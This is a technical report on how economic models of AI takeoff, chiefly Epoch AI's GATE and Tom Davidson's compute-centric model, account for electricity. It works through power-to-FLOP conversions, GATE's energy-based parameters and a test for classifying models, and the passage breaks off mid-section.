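# How economic models of AI takeoff, such as Epoch's GATE, represent energy

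## What a takeoff model calculates and how computation uses electricity

A takeoff model is a mathematical model of how AI progress, automation and economic growth drive one another over time. Economists and AI researchers use such models to study a future in which AI systems take over a growing share of human work and output grows much faster than in the past. One example is the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), which the research organisation Epoch AI published in March 2025 with an online version that users can adjust. "Endogenous" means that the model's equations determine investment and technical progress, so the user does not have to set them year by year.

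Computers run on electricity, so every takeoff projection implies some demand for power, even if the model has no variable for it. Calculating that demand requires knowing what counts as computation in these models and how much electricity a given amount of computation uses.

### From investment to automation and back

The models share a loop in which investors pay for computing hardware and for research that improves it. The extra computation lets developers build more capable AI systems and run more copies of them. Those systems take over tasks from people, output rises, and part of the additional output pays for more hardware and research. Epoch AI calls this an automation feedback loop in its documentation for GATE. In GATE, a single imaginary planner decides how much to reinvest, weighing people's consumption today against their consumption later.

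The loop depends on the assumption that AI systems trained with more computation can automate more complex tasks. According to *GATE* (2025), the paper that presents the model, a 2023 model by Tom Davidson and a 2024 model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh make the same assumption. The evidence for this assumption comes from scaling laws, regularities that let researchers predict an AI system's performance from the computation used to train it. The approach leaves out other factors, such as the availability and quality of data.

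The unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single elementary calculation such as multiplying two numbers. Because the totals are so large, they are written in a shorthand in which 1e15 means a 1 followed by 15 zeros.

AI systems use computation in two phases. During training, a system adjusts its parameters, or weights, to fit a large body of data. During inference, the trained system answers questions or carries out work. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent frontier training run at around 1e26 FLOP and a single chatbot response at around 1e14. A developer pays for training once and can then copy the weights freely, but pays for inference with every use. Within limits, a developer can trade one for the other. The GATE paper estimates that ten to a hundred times as much inference computation can make up for a tenfold shortfall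 in training computation, for instance by letting a system reason for longer.

A takeoff model must track how much computation the economy can perform. The compute stock is the number of operations that all installed AI hardware can perform in a year. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, and software efficiency measures that gain relative to the model's first year. Effective compute is the compute stock multiplied by software efficiency. If the compute stock doubles while software efficiency quadruples, effective compute rises eightfold, but only the doubling of the stock requires more electricity, because better software runs on existing machines. Converting a projection of effective compute into energy therefore requires first dividing by software efficiency.

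Hardware price-performance is the number of operations per year that one dollar of hardware buys, while energy efficiency is the number of operations per joule of electricity. If a chipmaker halves the price of a chip without changing its design, the chip's price-performance doubles but its energy efficiency stays the same.

A takeoff model converts computation into labour by counting digital workers. A digital worker is the amount of computation that does the work of one human on a given task. If a task takes 1e22 FLOP a year per worker, then 1e28 FLOP a year supplies a million digital workers for it. Training mainly determines which tasks AI can perform, and inference determines how many digital workers perform them. Full automation is the point at which AI systems can perform every economically useful task in the model, even if digital workers are still scarce. In the post that announced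 GATE, Epoch AI (2025) acknowledges that disembodied AI can replace human labour on every task in the model, although much of that work would probably require robots in practice.

### How tasks combine into output

A production function is a rule that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. For example, a workshop's daily output might equal the square root of the product of the number of workers and the number of machines. With 100 workers and 100 machines, it makes 100 units a day. Doubling only the workers raises output to about 141, and doubling both raises it to 200. In GATE, the inputs are capital, labour and, if the user chooses, something in fixed supply such as land. The labour input combines many tasks, each of which humans or digital workers can do.

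Tasks are complementary when output needs all of them and a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another. For example, developing a medicine requires both designing molecules and running clinical trials. If AI makes design a hundred times faster but trials take as long as before, few additional medicines reach patients, and trials become the scarce and valuable step.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, puts a number on how easily one input can replace another. For two equally important tasks, performed in quantities a and b, the standard formula for their combined output T is

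T = (½a^ρ + ½b^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

One unit of each task gives an output of 1. If a then rises to 100, output climbs to about 30 with an elasticity of 2. With an elasticity of 0.5, it reaches only 1.98, and no further increase in a can take it past 2. When the elasticity is below one, a scarce input limits how much the other inputs can raise output. GATE permits only elasticities below one between tasks, so the tasks that humans still do limit output until they are automated. Electricity could limit output in the same way if a model included it as an input.

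### From watts to operations

Power is the rate of energy use. A watt is one joule per second, so a device that draws 1,000 watts for an hour uses 3.6 million joules, or one kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* puts the average US household's consumption at 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which is equivalent to a steady draw of about 1.1 kilowatts over the year's 8,760 hours. A shortage of power stations or grid connections limits power, while electricity tariffs mostly charge for energy.

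A year has about 3.15e7 seconds, which gives the conversion between electricity and computation:

operations per year = power (watts) × energy efficiency (FLOP per joule) × 3.15e7 seconds

Watts multiplied by seconds are joules, and joules multiplied by FLOP per joule are FLOP.

Nvidia's H100 is a useful example because GATE's starting values refer to it. It is a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computation. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) gives its peak rate as 989 trillion FLOP per second, or about 1e15, for numbers stored in 16 bits. Nvidia's product page lists twice as much, 1,979 trillion, which applies only when the chip can skip half of the multiplications. Using 8-bit numbers also roughly doubles the rate, so a figure for FLOP per second is hard to interpret without the number format.

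An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) estimates a total of 1,389 watts per H100 after adding the chip's share of the surrounding processors, memory, storage and networking. Cooling and losses in power distribution use more electricity, which engineers account for with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a facility's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment. The paper uses a PUE of 1.25 and assumes that the equipment runs at 80% of its full load on average. These two factors cancel, so the average draw from the grid is also about 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

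Peak demand is higher, at about 1,700 watts, which Epoch AI gets by multiplying the 700 watts by 1.96 for supporting hardware and by a PUE of 1.2, then rounding up. Epoch AI's later breakdown for Nvidia's newer GB200 systems has a total overhead factor of 2.44, which would also put a 700-watt chip at about 1.7 kilowatts. So 1.4 kilowatts is a fair figure for an H100's average draw over a year, and 1.7 kilowatts for the capacity that a data centre must have ready.

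Dividing 1e15 FLOP per second by 1,400 joules per second gives about 7e11 FLOP per joule. For one gigawatt, or 1e9 watts:

1e9 × 7e11 × 3.15e7 ≈ 2e28 FLOP per year

The table repeats the calculation for each of the power figures, with the chip at its peak rate throughout.

| What the power figure includes | Watts per H100 | FLOP per joule | FLOP per year from 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip alone | 700 | 1.4e12 | 4.5e28 |
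| Whole facility, average draw | 1,400 | 7.1e11 | 2.2e28 |
| Whole facility, peak draw | 1,700 | 5.9e11 | 1.9e28 |

Choosing between average and peak draw makes little difference at this level of precision, but omitting the overheads more than doubles the computation that a gigawatt seems to support.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the power digital workers would use. The GATE documentation cites an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith that the human brain does the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP per second, which is about the rate of one H100. A million digital workers that each needed this much computation would draw 1.4 gigawatts. If software became ten times as efficient, they would draw 0.14 gigawatts.

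### What real utilisation changes

No chip calculates at its peak rate all year. Chips wait for data from memory and for results from other chips, and they stand idle when a job crashes. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the usual measure of how close they come to their peak rate. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines it as the rate of calculation that an AI model's actual progress requires, divided by the hardware's peak rate.

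Epoch AI assumes 40% utilization in its projections to 2030. Recent measurements are often lower. Pedersen and colleagues at Nvidia reviewed a group of large internal clusters over two weeks and found that training averaged about 20%, below the healthy range of 35–50%. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the training of an AI model on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, reports 21% in steady operation and 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included. Self-reported figures can also be too high. One job in the Nvidia review logged 54%, but hardware counters measured 26%.

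When chips do less useful computation than their peak, their electricity use falls by a smaller proportion. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, found that servers with eight H100s averaged no more than 76% of their 10.2-kilowatt rating during training, even on demanding workloads. That is close to the 80% in the calculation by Patel and colleagues. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, measured a maximum of about 8.4 kilowatts on the same type of server. Rated power thus overstates the maximum draw by about a fifth and the average draw by at least 30%, while peak FLOP overstates useful computation by a factor of two or more. One reason for the gap is that a chip draws power while moving data, even when it completes few useful operations.

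A reasonable approximation holds the average draw at 1.4 kilowatts and reduces only the number of operations as utilisation falls. One gigawatt then yields about 9e27 useful FLOP a year at 40% utilisation and 4.5e27 at 20%. This somewhat overstates the energy per operation at low utilisation, where the draw probably falls a little.

The right conversion figure depends on whether a model measures compute as peak capacity or as operations actually performed. GATE's starting value for price-performance assumes that an H100 performs 1e15 FLOP every second of the year, so GATE's compute stock is a peak capacity and the matching conversion is 2e28 FLOP per gigawatt-year. The lower figures apply to models that count operations actually performed. Confusing the two conventions changes the estimate of electricity demand by a factor of 2.5 to 5.

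### Where electricity can enter a model

Some models make electricity an explicit input. Each operation requires a stated amount of energy, and the equations include electricity's supply, price or both. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, do this in the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which links energy, land use and climate. They multiply AI computation by joules per FLOP, the inverse of the conversion above, and AI then competes with other users in the model's electricity market. In GCAM, rising incomes increase the demand for AI, but AI does not automate work or speed up growth, so GCAM is not a takeoff model.

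Their work also shows how far energy figures can diverge. Their baseline value converts to about 1.3e10 FLOP per joule, roughly a fiftieth of the peak figure for an H100. They derived it from estimates of GPU and data-centre performance in 2023, then doubled the energy per operation to match electricity statistics. Anyone who reuses such a coefficient has to check which hardware it describes and whether it is based on peak or useful operations.

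Other models include electricity in the cost of compute. Each dollar buys a certain number of operations and covers electricity as well as chips and buildings. A user who knows electricity's share of that cost can account for higher electricity prices, but these models don't track the amount of power available, so they can't represent a shortage.

A model can also omit electricity entirely, with neither a quantity nor a cost for it. Its equations may look identical to those of a model that includes electricity in the price of computation, because both use a single price. Telling them apart requires reading the sources behind the parameters to see whether the modellers counted electricity when they estimated that price.

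An analyst can add the missing constraint as a power ceiling or as a higher electricity price. A power ceiling is an upper limit, in watts, on the electricity available to AI at a given time. Chip efficiency determines how many operations that power allows. At the efficiency of an H100, 100 gigawatts allow about 2e30 FLOP a year, however much money investors offer. A higher electricity price doesn't set a fixed limit, but it makes each operation more expensive, so investors either spend more for the same computation or settle for less. Both options directly affect only physical computation, so software efficiency can keep rising under either.

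## Finding where energy enters GATE

GATE has no variable for watts, joules or the price of electricity. But its developers used energy figures to set two of its default parameters, and other parts of the model could represent a power shortage. To find all of these places, a reader has to follow the equations from investment to output and check the calculation behind each number.

### The three modules

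GATE consists of a compute module, an automation module and a production module. In the compute module, the planner buys AI hardware, which adds to the compute stock Q:

change in Q per year = I_q × H − δ_Q × Q

I_q is the part of the spending that becomes working hardware, H is hardware price-performance, and δ_Q is the share of the stock that fails or becomes obsolete each year. Epoch AI sets δ_Q at 30%, citing the Titan supercomputer, whose GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average.

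The planner also pays for research, which raises H and software efficiency S. For hardware, the growth rate is

growth of H = θ × R^λ × H^(−φ) × Λ

R is yearly spending on hardware research, and θ, λ and φ are constants. With the default λ of 0.14, doubling R speeds up progress by only about 10%. The exponent φ makes further gains harder as chips improve. The last factor, Λ, starts at 1 and falls to zero as H approaches a maximum, H^max:

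Λ = (log H^max − log H) / (log H^max − log H(0))

Software efficiency follows an equation of the same form, with its own constants and maximum, S^max. Growth starts at 27.5% a year for hardware and 70% for software. Effective compute is S multiplied by the usable part of Q.

In the automation module, the planner divides effective compute between training and inference. Extra inference can multiply the effect of the largest training run by up to about 316. AI can perform 10% of tasks at the start. That share begins to rise when the combined measure of training and inference reaches roughly 4e30 FLOP, and reaches 100% at about 3e36 (10^36.5). With the maximum multiplier of 316, full automation therefore requires a training run of about 1e34 effective FLOP. A digital worker needs 1e15 effective FLOP a year for the easiest task and 1e24 for the hardest. All of these requirements are amounts of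 computation, with no reference to energy.

The production module turns labour and capital into output:

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

T is the combined labour of humans and digital workers, K is conventional capital such as factories and buildings, and F is an input in fixed supply. A is a constant for general productivity, and α is 0.35 by default. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6 (ρ = −0.65).

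The table lists the defaults that matter most for energy, with the ranges in the GATE paper.

| Parameter | Default | Permitted range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial price-performance, H(0) | 1e18 FLOP/year/$ | 1e17 to 1e19 | Speed and price of an H100 |
| Maximum price-performance, H^max | 1e23 FLOP/year/$ | 1e21 to 1e25 | Chip physics and electricity price |
| Maximum software efficiency, S^max | 1e4 | 50 to 1e8 | Past progress and rough theoretical arguments |
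| Physical compute limit, C_L | 2e38 FLOP/year | 8.6e34 to 5e41 | Heat that the Earth can shed |
| Adjustment cost exponent, χ | 4 | 3 to 5 | Chip supply chain |
| Adjustment timescale, a_Q | 2 years | 1 to 4 | Time to build chip factories |
| Exponent on the fixed factor, μ | 0 | 0 to 0.3 | Modelling choice |

### The price of computation today

In the model's first year, a dollar buys hardware that can perform 1e18 FLOP per year. Epoch AI calculates this from an H100's peak rate and its purchase price:

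(1e15 FLOP per second × 3.15e7 seconds) / $40,000 ≈ 8e17 FLOP per year per dollar

The main text of the GATE paper gives a price of $30,000 instead, which yields 1.05e18. Both results round to 1e18.

The same passage lists the costs of a large installation beyond its chips: cooling, power delivery, networking, electricity, maintenance, software development and staff. None of these costs enters the calculation of H(0). The parameter appendix shows that GATE's price of computation covers only the chip, though someone who read only the main text could easily conclude that it also covers electricity.

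Electricity is also missing from the planner's budget. The planner divides each year's output among consumption, conventional capital, AI hardware, hardware research and software research. The budget has no item for operating the hardware, so an installed chip costs nothing to run until it fails or becomes obsolete. Power stations would count as conventional capital, but no equation links K to the compute stock, so the planner can multiply Q a thousandfold without building any power stations.

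Leaving out electricity makes little difference to the starting price. An H100 with an average draw of 1.4 kilowatts uses about 12,300 kilowatt-hours a year, which cost $1,230 at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. If 30% of chips drop out each year, the average chip lasts 3.3 years and uses about $4,100 of electricity. That is 10% of a $40,000 purchase price, or 14% of $30,000. Including electricity would lower H(0) by about a tenth, while the permitted range extends a factor of ten in either direction. The omission matters more in later years if the price of chips per operation falls faster than their electricity use per operation.

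GATE's figure for initial hardware spending probably covers more than chips. Epoch AI sets it at $200 billion a year, based on major technology companies' spending of about $50 billion a quarter in 2024. Spending on AI infrastructure normally includes buildings and electrical equipment as well as chips. GATE converts these dollars into computation at the price of chips alone, which overstates how much computation they buy.

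### The electricity price behind the hardware ceiling

The maximum for hardware price-performance is the only default that depends on an electricity price. GATE's developers follow a procedure that Tom Davidson proposed in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy.

They start from the energy efficiency of the best possible chip. Nearly all current processors use a technology called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor), and a 2023 paper by Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu puts its physical limit at about 5e15 FLOP per joule. The developers then assume that electricity becomes ten times cheaper, falling from $0.10 to $0.01 per kilowatt-hour. At that price, a dollar would buy 100 kilowatt-hours, or 3.6e8 joules:

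5e15 FLOP per joule × 3.6e8 joules per dollar ≈ 1.8e24 FLOP per dollar

They round this down to 1e24 and spread the cost of the hardware over ten years, which gives 1e23 FLOP per year per dollar.

This calculation assumes that computation can never cost less than the electricity it uses, so even if chips were free, a dollar would buy only about 1e24 operations. That is a sensible limit on the full cost of computation, but H(0), the value at the start of the simulation, includes the cost of the chip and not the electricity, whereas H^max does the opposite.

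The two ends also use different number formats. The H100's 1e15 FLOP per second is for 16-bit numbers, while the limit of 5e15 FLOP per joule is for 4-bit numbers, which take much less energy to process. The developers note that the limit for 16-bit numbers would be about 3e14 FLOP per joule, but use the 4-bit figure in their calculation.

| Number format | Electricity price per kWh | H^max before rounding |
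|---|---|---|
| 4-bit (published calculation) | $0.01 | 1.8e23 |
| 4-bit | $0.10 | 1.8e22 |
| 16-bit | $0.01 | 1.1e22 |
| 16-bit | $0.10 | 1.1e21 |

With 16-bit numbers and today's electricity price, the ceiling is almost at the bottom of the permitted range. But these values assume that hardware lasts ten years. GATE's depreciation rate implies an average of 3.3 years, which would triple each value.

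Going from an H100 chip's 1.4e12 FLOP per joule to the 16-bit limit is a gain of about 220 times, while going to the 4-bit limit is a gain of 3,500 times. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* supports the lower figure, estimating that FLOP per joule can still improve by about a factor of 100 within the current paradigm. It also estimates a total gain of about a million times if chips approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. That would take a technology beyond the one that GATE's developers assume.

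The electricity price behind H^max matters mainly in the long run and has only a weak effect in the early years of a simulation. Λ starts at 1 with any ceiling. Once hardware has become ten times better, Λ is 0.80 with the default ceiling and 0.75 with a ceiling of 1e22. Hardware progress is then about 6% slower with the lower ceiling, even though that ceiling corresponds to electricity that costs ten times as much. The gap widens as H rises, and after a thousandfold improvement the two values are 0.40 and 0.25. GATE's developers give no source for the tenfold fall in the electricity price.

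### A limit on heat

GATE also limits the total amount of computation. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, and the developers reason that too much of it would harm the environment. They calculate the usable compute stock with a function that levels off:

usable compute = g(Q) = Q / (Q/C_L + 1)

If Q is 1% of the limit C_L, the function removes about 1% of the stock. If Q equals C_L, only half of the stock is usable, and reaching 90% of the limit requires a stock of nine times C_L. The function therefore reduces usable compute well before the stock reaches the limit, and usable compute never quite reaches C_L, whereas a grid connection delivers its full rated power and no more.

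To set C_L, the developers first estimate how much heat the Earth radiates into space. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives this amount from the planet's surface area and temperature. They report about 5e24 joules a year, although the radius and temperature in their footnote give about 7e24. They then allow computation to produce 1% of the Earth's heat and assume that chips have reached the limit of CMOS efficiency:

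5e22 joules per year × 5e15 FLOP per joule = 2.5e38 FLOP per year

The published value is 2e38. The difference probably comes from an inconsistency in the paper, which gives the efficiency limit as 4e15 FLOP per joule in a footnote and 5e15 in the appendix. Using 4e15 gives exactly 2e38. The developers calculate the ends of the permitted range from efficiencies of 1.6e14 and 1e17 FLOP per joule, which are two standard deviations below and above their central estimate. These values also fit a central estimate of 4e15 and not 5e15. The inconsistency changes C_L by only 25%, but anyone who reproduces the calculation should expect the mismatch.

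The default value of C_L allows computation to use 5e22 joules a year, a constant draw of 1.6 million gigawatts. That is about a hundred times the world's current energy use from all sources, which Epoch AI puts at 5e20 joules a year, so C_L is not a forecast of how much electricity AI could get. The default limit is 100 million times the 2e30 FLOP a year that 100 gigawatts supports with H100-class chips.

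Even the lowest permitted value, 8.6e34, is about 40,000 times what 100 gigawatts supports. Epoch AI arrives at it by assuming that AI can use all the energy the world uses now, including the fuel for cars, ships and heating, which accounts for a factor of about 160. Most of the remaining gap, a factor of about 225, comes from assuming chips far more efficient than an H100.

C_L also stays constant throughout the simulation, although the heat released per operation depends on the chips in use. With H100-class chips, 2e38 FLOP a year would release more than 50 times as much heat as the Earth radiates. A limit of 1% of the heat the Earth radiates would allow only about 3.5e34 FLOP a year on these chips, which is below the lowest value GATE permits. So C_L describes the heat limit correctly only after chips reach their maximum efficiency.

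A user who wanted C_L to represent a realistic power ceiling would have to choose a value far outside the permitted range. The function also has no term for new power stations or better chips, both of which would raise the ceiling over time. GATE's numerical solver can give unreliable results for extreme parameter values. On a shorter documentation page, Epoch AI recommends that users who get an unintuitive result change the parameters slightly to see whether the result changes substantially.

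### The cost of expanding quickly

Adjustment costs slow down the growth of compute in GATE. When the planner enlarges the stock quickly, a growing share of the money goes to overcoming bottlenecks. Total spending I_Q depends on the hardware actually gained, I_q, in the following way:

I_Q = Q / (χ × a_Q × H) × [(a_Q × I_q × H / Q + 1)^χ − 1]

The term I_q × H / Q is new hardware as a share of the existing stock. With the default exponent of 4 and timescale of two years, the formula gives these costs.

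| New hardware per year, as a share of the stock | Growth of the stock after depreciation | Spending per dollar of hardware gained |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −20% | $1.34 |
| 30% | 0% | $2.31 |
| 50% | 20% | $3.75 |
| 100% | 70% | $10.00 |
| 200% | 170% | $39.00 |

Replacing only the hardware that wears out more than doubles the price of new hardware, and adding as much hardware in a year as already exists costs ten times the price of the chips.

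Epoch AI gives an example of adjustment costs that doesn't match the formulas. It says that an economy with quadratic costs and a one-year timescale loses about 70% of its investment when it invests an amount equal to its existing stock. Both the formula above and the one for conventional capital give a loss of 27%, with the other 73% becoming new stock. With the default values for compute, the loss is 63%.

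The developers justify the steep costs by the difficulty of scaling up the lithography machines, advanced packaging and specialised chemicals needed to make chips. For the timescale, they rely on a study by John VerWey of 635 chip factories, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. The exponent has less support. The developers chose quadratic costs for conventional capital and assumed that costs for compute must be substantially steeper. They mention data centres once, among the things that take time to build, but don't mention power stations, transmission lines or grid connections.

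A user could raise the exponent or the timescale to represent slow grid connections, but the result would behave differently from a power shortage. Adjustment costs in GATE depend on how fast the number of operations grows. If replacing old chips with ones that are twice as efficient doubles the compute stock, electricity use stays the same, yet the planner pays the full adjustment cost. A planner who expands slowly never reaches a limit, however much power the hardware draws. Higher adjustment costs can therefore delay a build-up of compute, but they can't stop it at a given number of gigawatts.

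### A factor in fixed supply

The production function already has a term, F, for a scarce resource that investment can't increase. The developers suggest it could represent land or natural resources. By default, F's exponent μ is zero, so F has no effect on output.

A positive exponent introduces diminishing returns. If combined labour T and capital K both increase tenfold, so does output when μ is zero. Output rises only 7.9-fold when μ is 0.1, and fivefold when μ is 0.3, the highest permitted value. This matters a lot after full automation, when investment can increase labour as well as capital. The economy could then keep growing at a steady rate by adding more of both, but a fixed factor makes each further expansion add proportionally less to output.

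F represents electricity poorly. It stays constant for the whole simulation, whereas electricity supply can grow. It also affects the production of all goods but has no direct link to computation, so the planner can still build and run any number of chips. The production function has an elasticity of substitution of one between F and the other inputs. A shortage of F therefore reduces output but never caps it, because enough additional labour and capital can always compensate. Modelling an essential input with few substitutes would require an elasticity below one, like the one GATE uses between tasks.

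### What the developers and reviewers wrote about energy

The GATE paper mentions "energy limitations" early on, but in its equations that phrase can refer only to the heat limit and the ceiling on hardware. The conclusion lists four directions for future work, the last of which covers obstacles to expanding compute that adjustment costs don't fully capture. "Energy requirements and electricity provision are one salient example," the authors write, adding chip manufacturing capacity and other infrastructure. They expect that modelling such bottlenecks "could substantially affect both the timing and degree of AI deployment."

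The GATE paper also mentions energy when it discusses general productivity, which the model holds constant. If AI could speed up research across the whole economy, growth could become so fast that the model would predict unlimited consumption. The model would then need limits on energy, heat and raw materials to keep the calculation manageable. Such an energy limit would mainly solve a mathematical problem in the distant future, and wouldn't necessarily describe power supply in the next ten years.

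Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* does not list electricity among the model's limitations. With the default parameters, about 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, immediately goes to AI development. The announcement calls this unrealistic and attributes it to simplifications such as leaving out robots.

Two of GATE's developers, Potlogea and Ho (2025), later looked for missing factors that might moderate the model's results. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, they considered its default prediction of 23% economic growth in 2027 far too high to be plausible. They describe three optional additions, which reduce the benefit that investors expect from research, make investors uncertain about how much AI can automate, and prevent workers from moving to other tasks. Even with all three, the model predicts annual growth above 30% around the time of full automation. They also acknowledge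 that critics have asked for the model to include robotics, market power and the slow spread of new technology, but neither these requests nor the three additions include electricity.

Energy is also absent from Potlogea and Ho's attempt to explain why actual investment is so far below the model's optimum. GATE's optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, while the largest commitments at the time were around $500 billion. They consider possible regulation, taxes, uncertain costs and investors' psychology, among other explanations. A power shortage would be another, because it would prevent anyone from putting $25 trillion of hardware to use in a year.

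Potlogea and Ho caution that a modeller who keeps adding bottlenecks may end up forcing the model to produce a desired result. This is a fair objection to restrictions that a modeller chooses because they lower growth. It applies less to electricity, because the modeller can set the size of the restriction from data on power stations, grid connections and chip efficiency before running the model.

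The two published reviews of GATE also leave out electricity. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praises the model's treatment of "physical limits and complementarity-driven bottlenecks". He asks for a better explanation of adjustment costs and doubts that the relationship between human and AI labour would stay constant over time. Both concerns are relevant to a power shortage, but Golub doesn't mention energy.

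Epoch AI also published comments by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who criticises GATE for effectively ignoring AI that exceeds human abilities. Greenblatt asks whether advanced AI could greatly speed up the construction of chip factories. He doesn't ask this about power stations, but the question applies to them too, since a ceiling on electricity would rise faster if AI and robots helped build them.

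As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's online documentation still gives the same default values and derivations for H(0), H^max and C_L, and the model still has no energy input. The documentation has two changes. The first is only in notation: the heat limit now appears as Q_max in the equation but still as C_L in the list of parameters. The second is that the stated range for maximum software efficiency is now 100 to 1e12.

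The paper is inconsistent about this maximum too, giving S^max as 1e4 in a table and 1e5 in the text that explains it. The current documentation uses 1e4. Full automation requires a training run of 1e34 effective FLOP. If the whole run took place at maximum software efficiency, it would take 1e30 physical operations with an S^max of 1e4 and 1e29 with 1e5, so the choice of S^max changes the electricity the run needs by a factor of ten.

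### Classifying each part of the model

With the default settings, most parts of GATE omit electricity, and only one includes it in the cost of compute.

| Part of GATE | Treatment of electricity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Initial price-performance, H(0) | Omitted | Uses only the price of a chip, and the budget has no operating costs |
| Maximum price-performance, H^max | Included in the cost of compute | Assumes electricity at $0.01 per kWh, but only as a long-run limit |
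| Physical compute limit, C_L | Omitted | Uses an amount of energy to limit heat, with no supply or price of electricity |
| Adjustment costs | Omitted | Reflect the difficulty of expanding chip production |
| Fixed factor, F | Omitted | Has an exponent of zero |

C_L is the hardest to classify. The developers multiply a number of joules by an energy efficiency, as an analyst would to calculate a power ceiling. But users see only the resulting number of operations, which is too high to limit computation at any plausible level of power supply. Lowering C_L would make it a rough power ceiling, and giving F a positive exponent could make electricity an explicit input to output, but the user would have to make either change.

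The price of electricity affects the results only through H^max, and that effect is small until hardware has improved many times over. For the years leading up to full automation, a default run of GATE effectively assumes that AI developers can get as much free electricity as they need.

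## Sorting other growth-and-automation models by how they treat energy

One of GATE's default values is based on an electricity price and another on a quantity of joules, but neither the price nor the quantity appears in the equations. Other models of growth and automation have different equations, and some don't include computing hardware, so an analyst needs a test that works for any of them.

### A test in three questions

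1. Quantity: does any variable or constraint have units of watts or joules?
2. Price: does an energy price enter any cost?
3. Path: would scarcer energy change the projected date of full automation or the growth of output?

A model's list of variables and their units usually shows whether it represents energy as a quantity. An energy figure counts only if users can change it and the model then recalculates everything that depends on it. GATE's limit on physical compute doesn't count, because users can change only a number of operations, not an energy figure.

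Whether a cost figure includes electricity depends on its source. A chip's purchase price excludes it, but a cloud company's hourly rent for the same chip includes it, because the company pays the electricity bill.

To answer the path question, an analyst halves the available energy or multiplies its price by ten, holds everything else fixed, and traces the effect through the equations. The analyst checks automation and output separately, because in some models a scarce input slows output without delaying automation.

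A model treats energy as an explicit input if the answers on quantity and path are yes, and as part of the cost of compute if only an energy price appears. If all three answers are no, the model omits energy. By this test, GATE mostly omits energy, since it uses an energy price only in its hardware ceiling.

The test classifies models by their equations rather than by their modellers' opinions about energy. When a paper never mentions electricity, readers can't tell whether the modeller considered it plentiful or didn't think about it.

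### Davidson's compute-centric model

GATE borrows several parts from Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, including its estimate of the returns to hardware research and its method for calculating the hardware ceiling. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) splits the growth of the largest training run, measured in effective compute, into three terms:

g(effective compute) = g(spending on compute) + g(price-performance) + g(software efficiency)

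Here g is a continuous growth rate, so 22% means growth of about 25% a year. Davidson further splits spending into the world total and the share that goes to the largest training run. The table gives his central estimates for the period after governments and companies recognise how valuable advanced AI could be. The last column, which this report adds, follows from how chips use electricity.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Extra electricity required |
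|---|---|---|
| Number of chips in the world | 22% | Yes, in proportion to the power each chip draws |
| Share of chips used for the largest run | 75%, until the share reaches about 10% | None in total, but more at the training sites |
| Price-performance | About 25% recently, eventually up to 88% | Only if energy efficiency improves more slowly |
| Software efficiency | 31% | None |

None of these terms has units of watts or joules. But Davidson simplifies by treating world spending on compute as a number of chips, and price-performance as the operations each chip can perform. An energy analyst can therefore multiply the number of chips by the power per chip to get electricity demand. In his medium scenario, five years pass between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. At 22% growth a year, the number of chips nearly triples in that time, and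 so does their electricity use if the power per chip stays the same.

Davidson bases the 22% on how fast the chipmaker TSMC has grown, how fast countries expanded munitions production in the Second World War, and how long a chip factory takes to build. He reasons that after AI systems learn a task, "the supply of computer chips will be the key bottleneck" on how many of them can run. The estimate uses no data on power stations or grid connections.

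An energy price enters *GATE* through the method it borrows to set its hardware ceiling. Each doubling of cumulative research spending currently produces about 5.2 doublings of price-performance, and this number falls towards zero as price-performance approaches the ceiling.

GATE's developers doubt that one can maximise operations per joule and joules per dollar separately, since some other bottleneck might take effect first. GATE's figure for operations per joule is also uncertain because the chip physics is. It comes from Epoch AI's *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, which adds up the energy that transistors and the wires between them use, drawing the unknown quantities at random from plausible ranges. One standard deviation in the result is a factor of five in either direction, so a tenfold error in the electricity price matters somewhat more than a one-standard-deviation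 error in the physics.

Electricity also enters Davidson's estimate of what it costs to run AI, but only as part of the rent on chips. He takes a rent of $1 an hour for an A100, an older Nvidia chip that performs about 1e14 operations per second, and concludes that a system matching the human brain's estimated 1e15 would cost about $10 an hour. Electricity is a small part of that rent. Even an H100, which draws more power, uses only about $0.14 of electricity an hour at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. Based on this estimate, Davidson expects AI to be cheaper than a human by the time it can perform a given task, so he leaves running costs out of his measure of what AI can do. Raising the electricity price would therefore not change that measure.

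Davidson also limits spending on compute to 10% of world output. He starts from the roughly 60% of output that goes to wages and reduces it, partly to allow for "other costs of running AI systems", which he doesn't itemise. A neighbouring sentence and a later footnote in the report still put the limit at 30%. Both limits have little effect on the date of full automation, because his simulations typically reach it before spending gets to 10%.

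Physical capital such as machines and buildings limits output more strongly. If capital and technology stayed fixed while cognitive labour grew without limit, output would rise only about fourfold. An electricity shortage could limit output similarly, but this limit applies to the production of goods and affects computation only through the money available to buy chips.

To add a power limit, an analyst can cap the number of chips:

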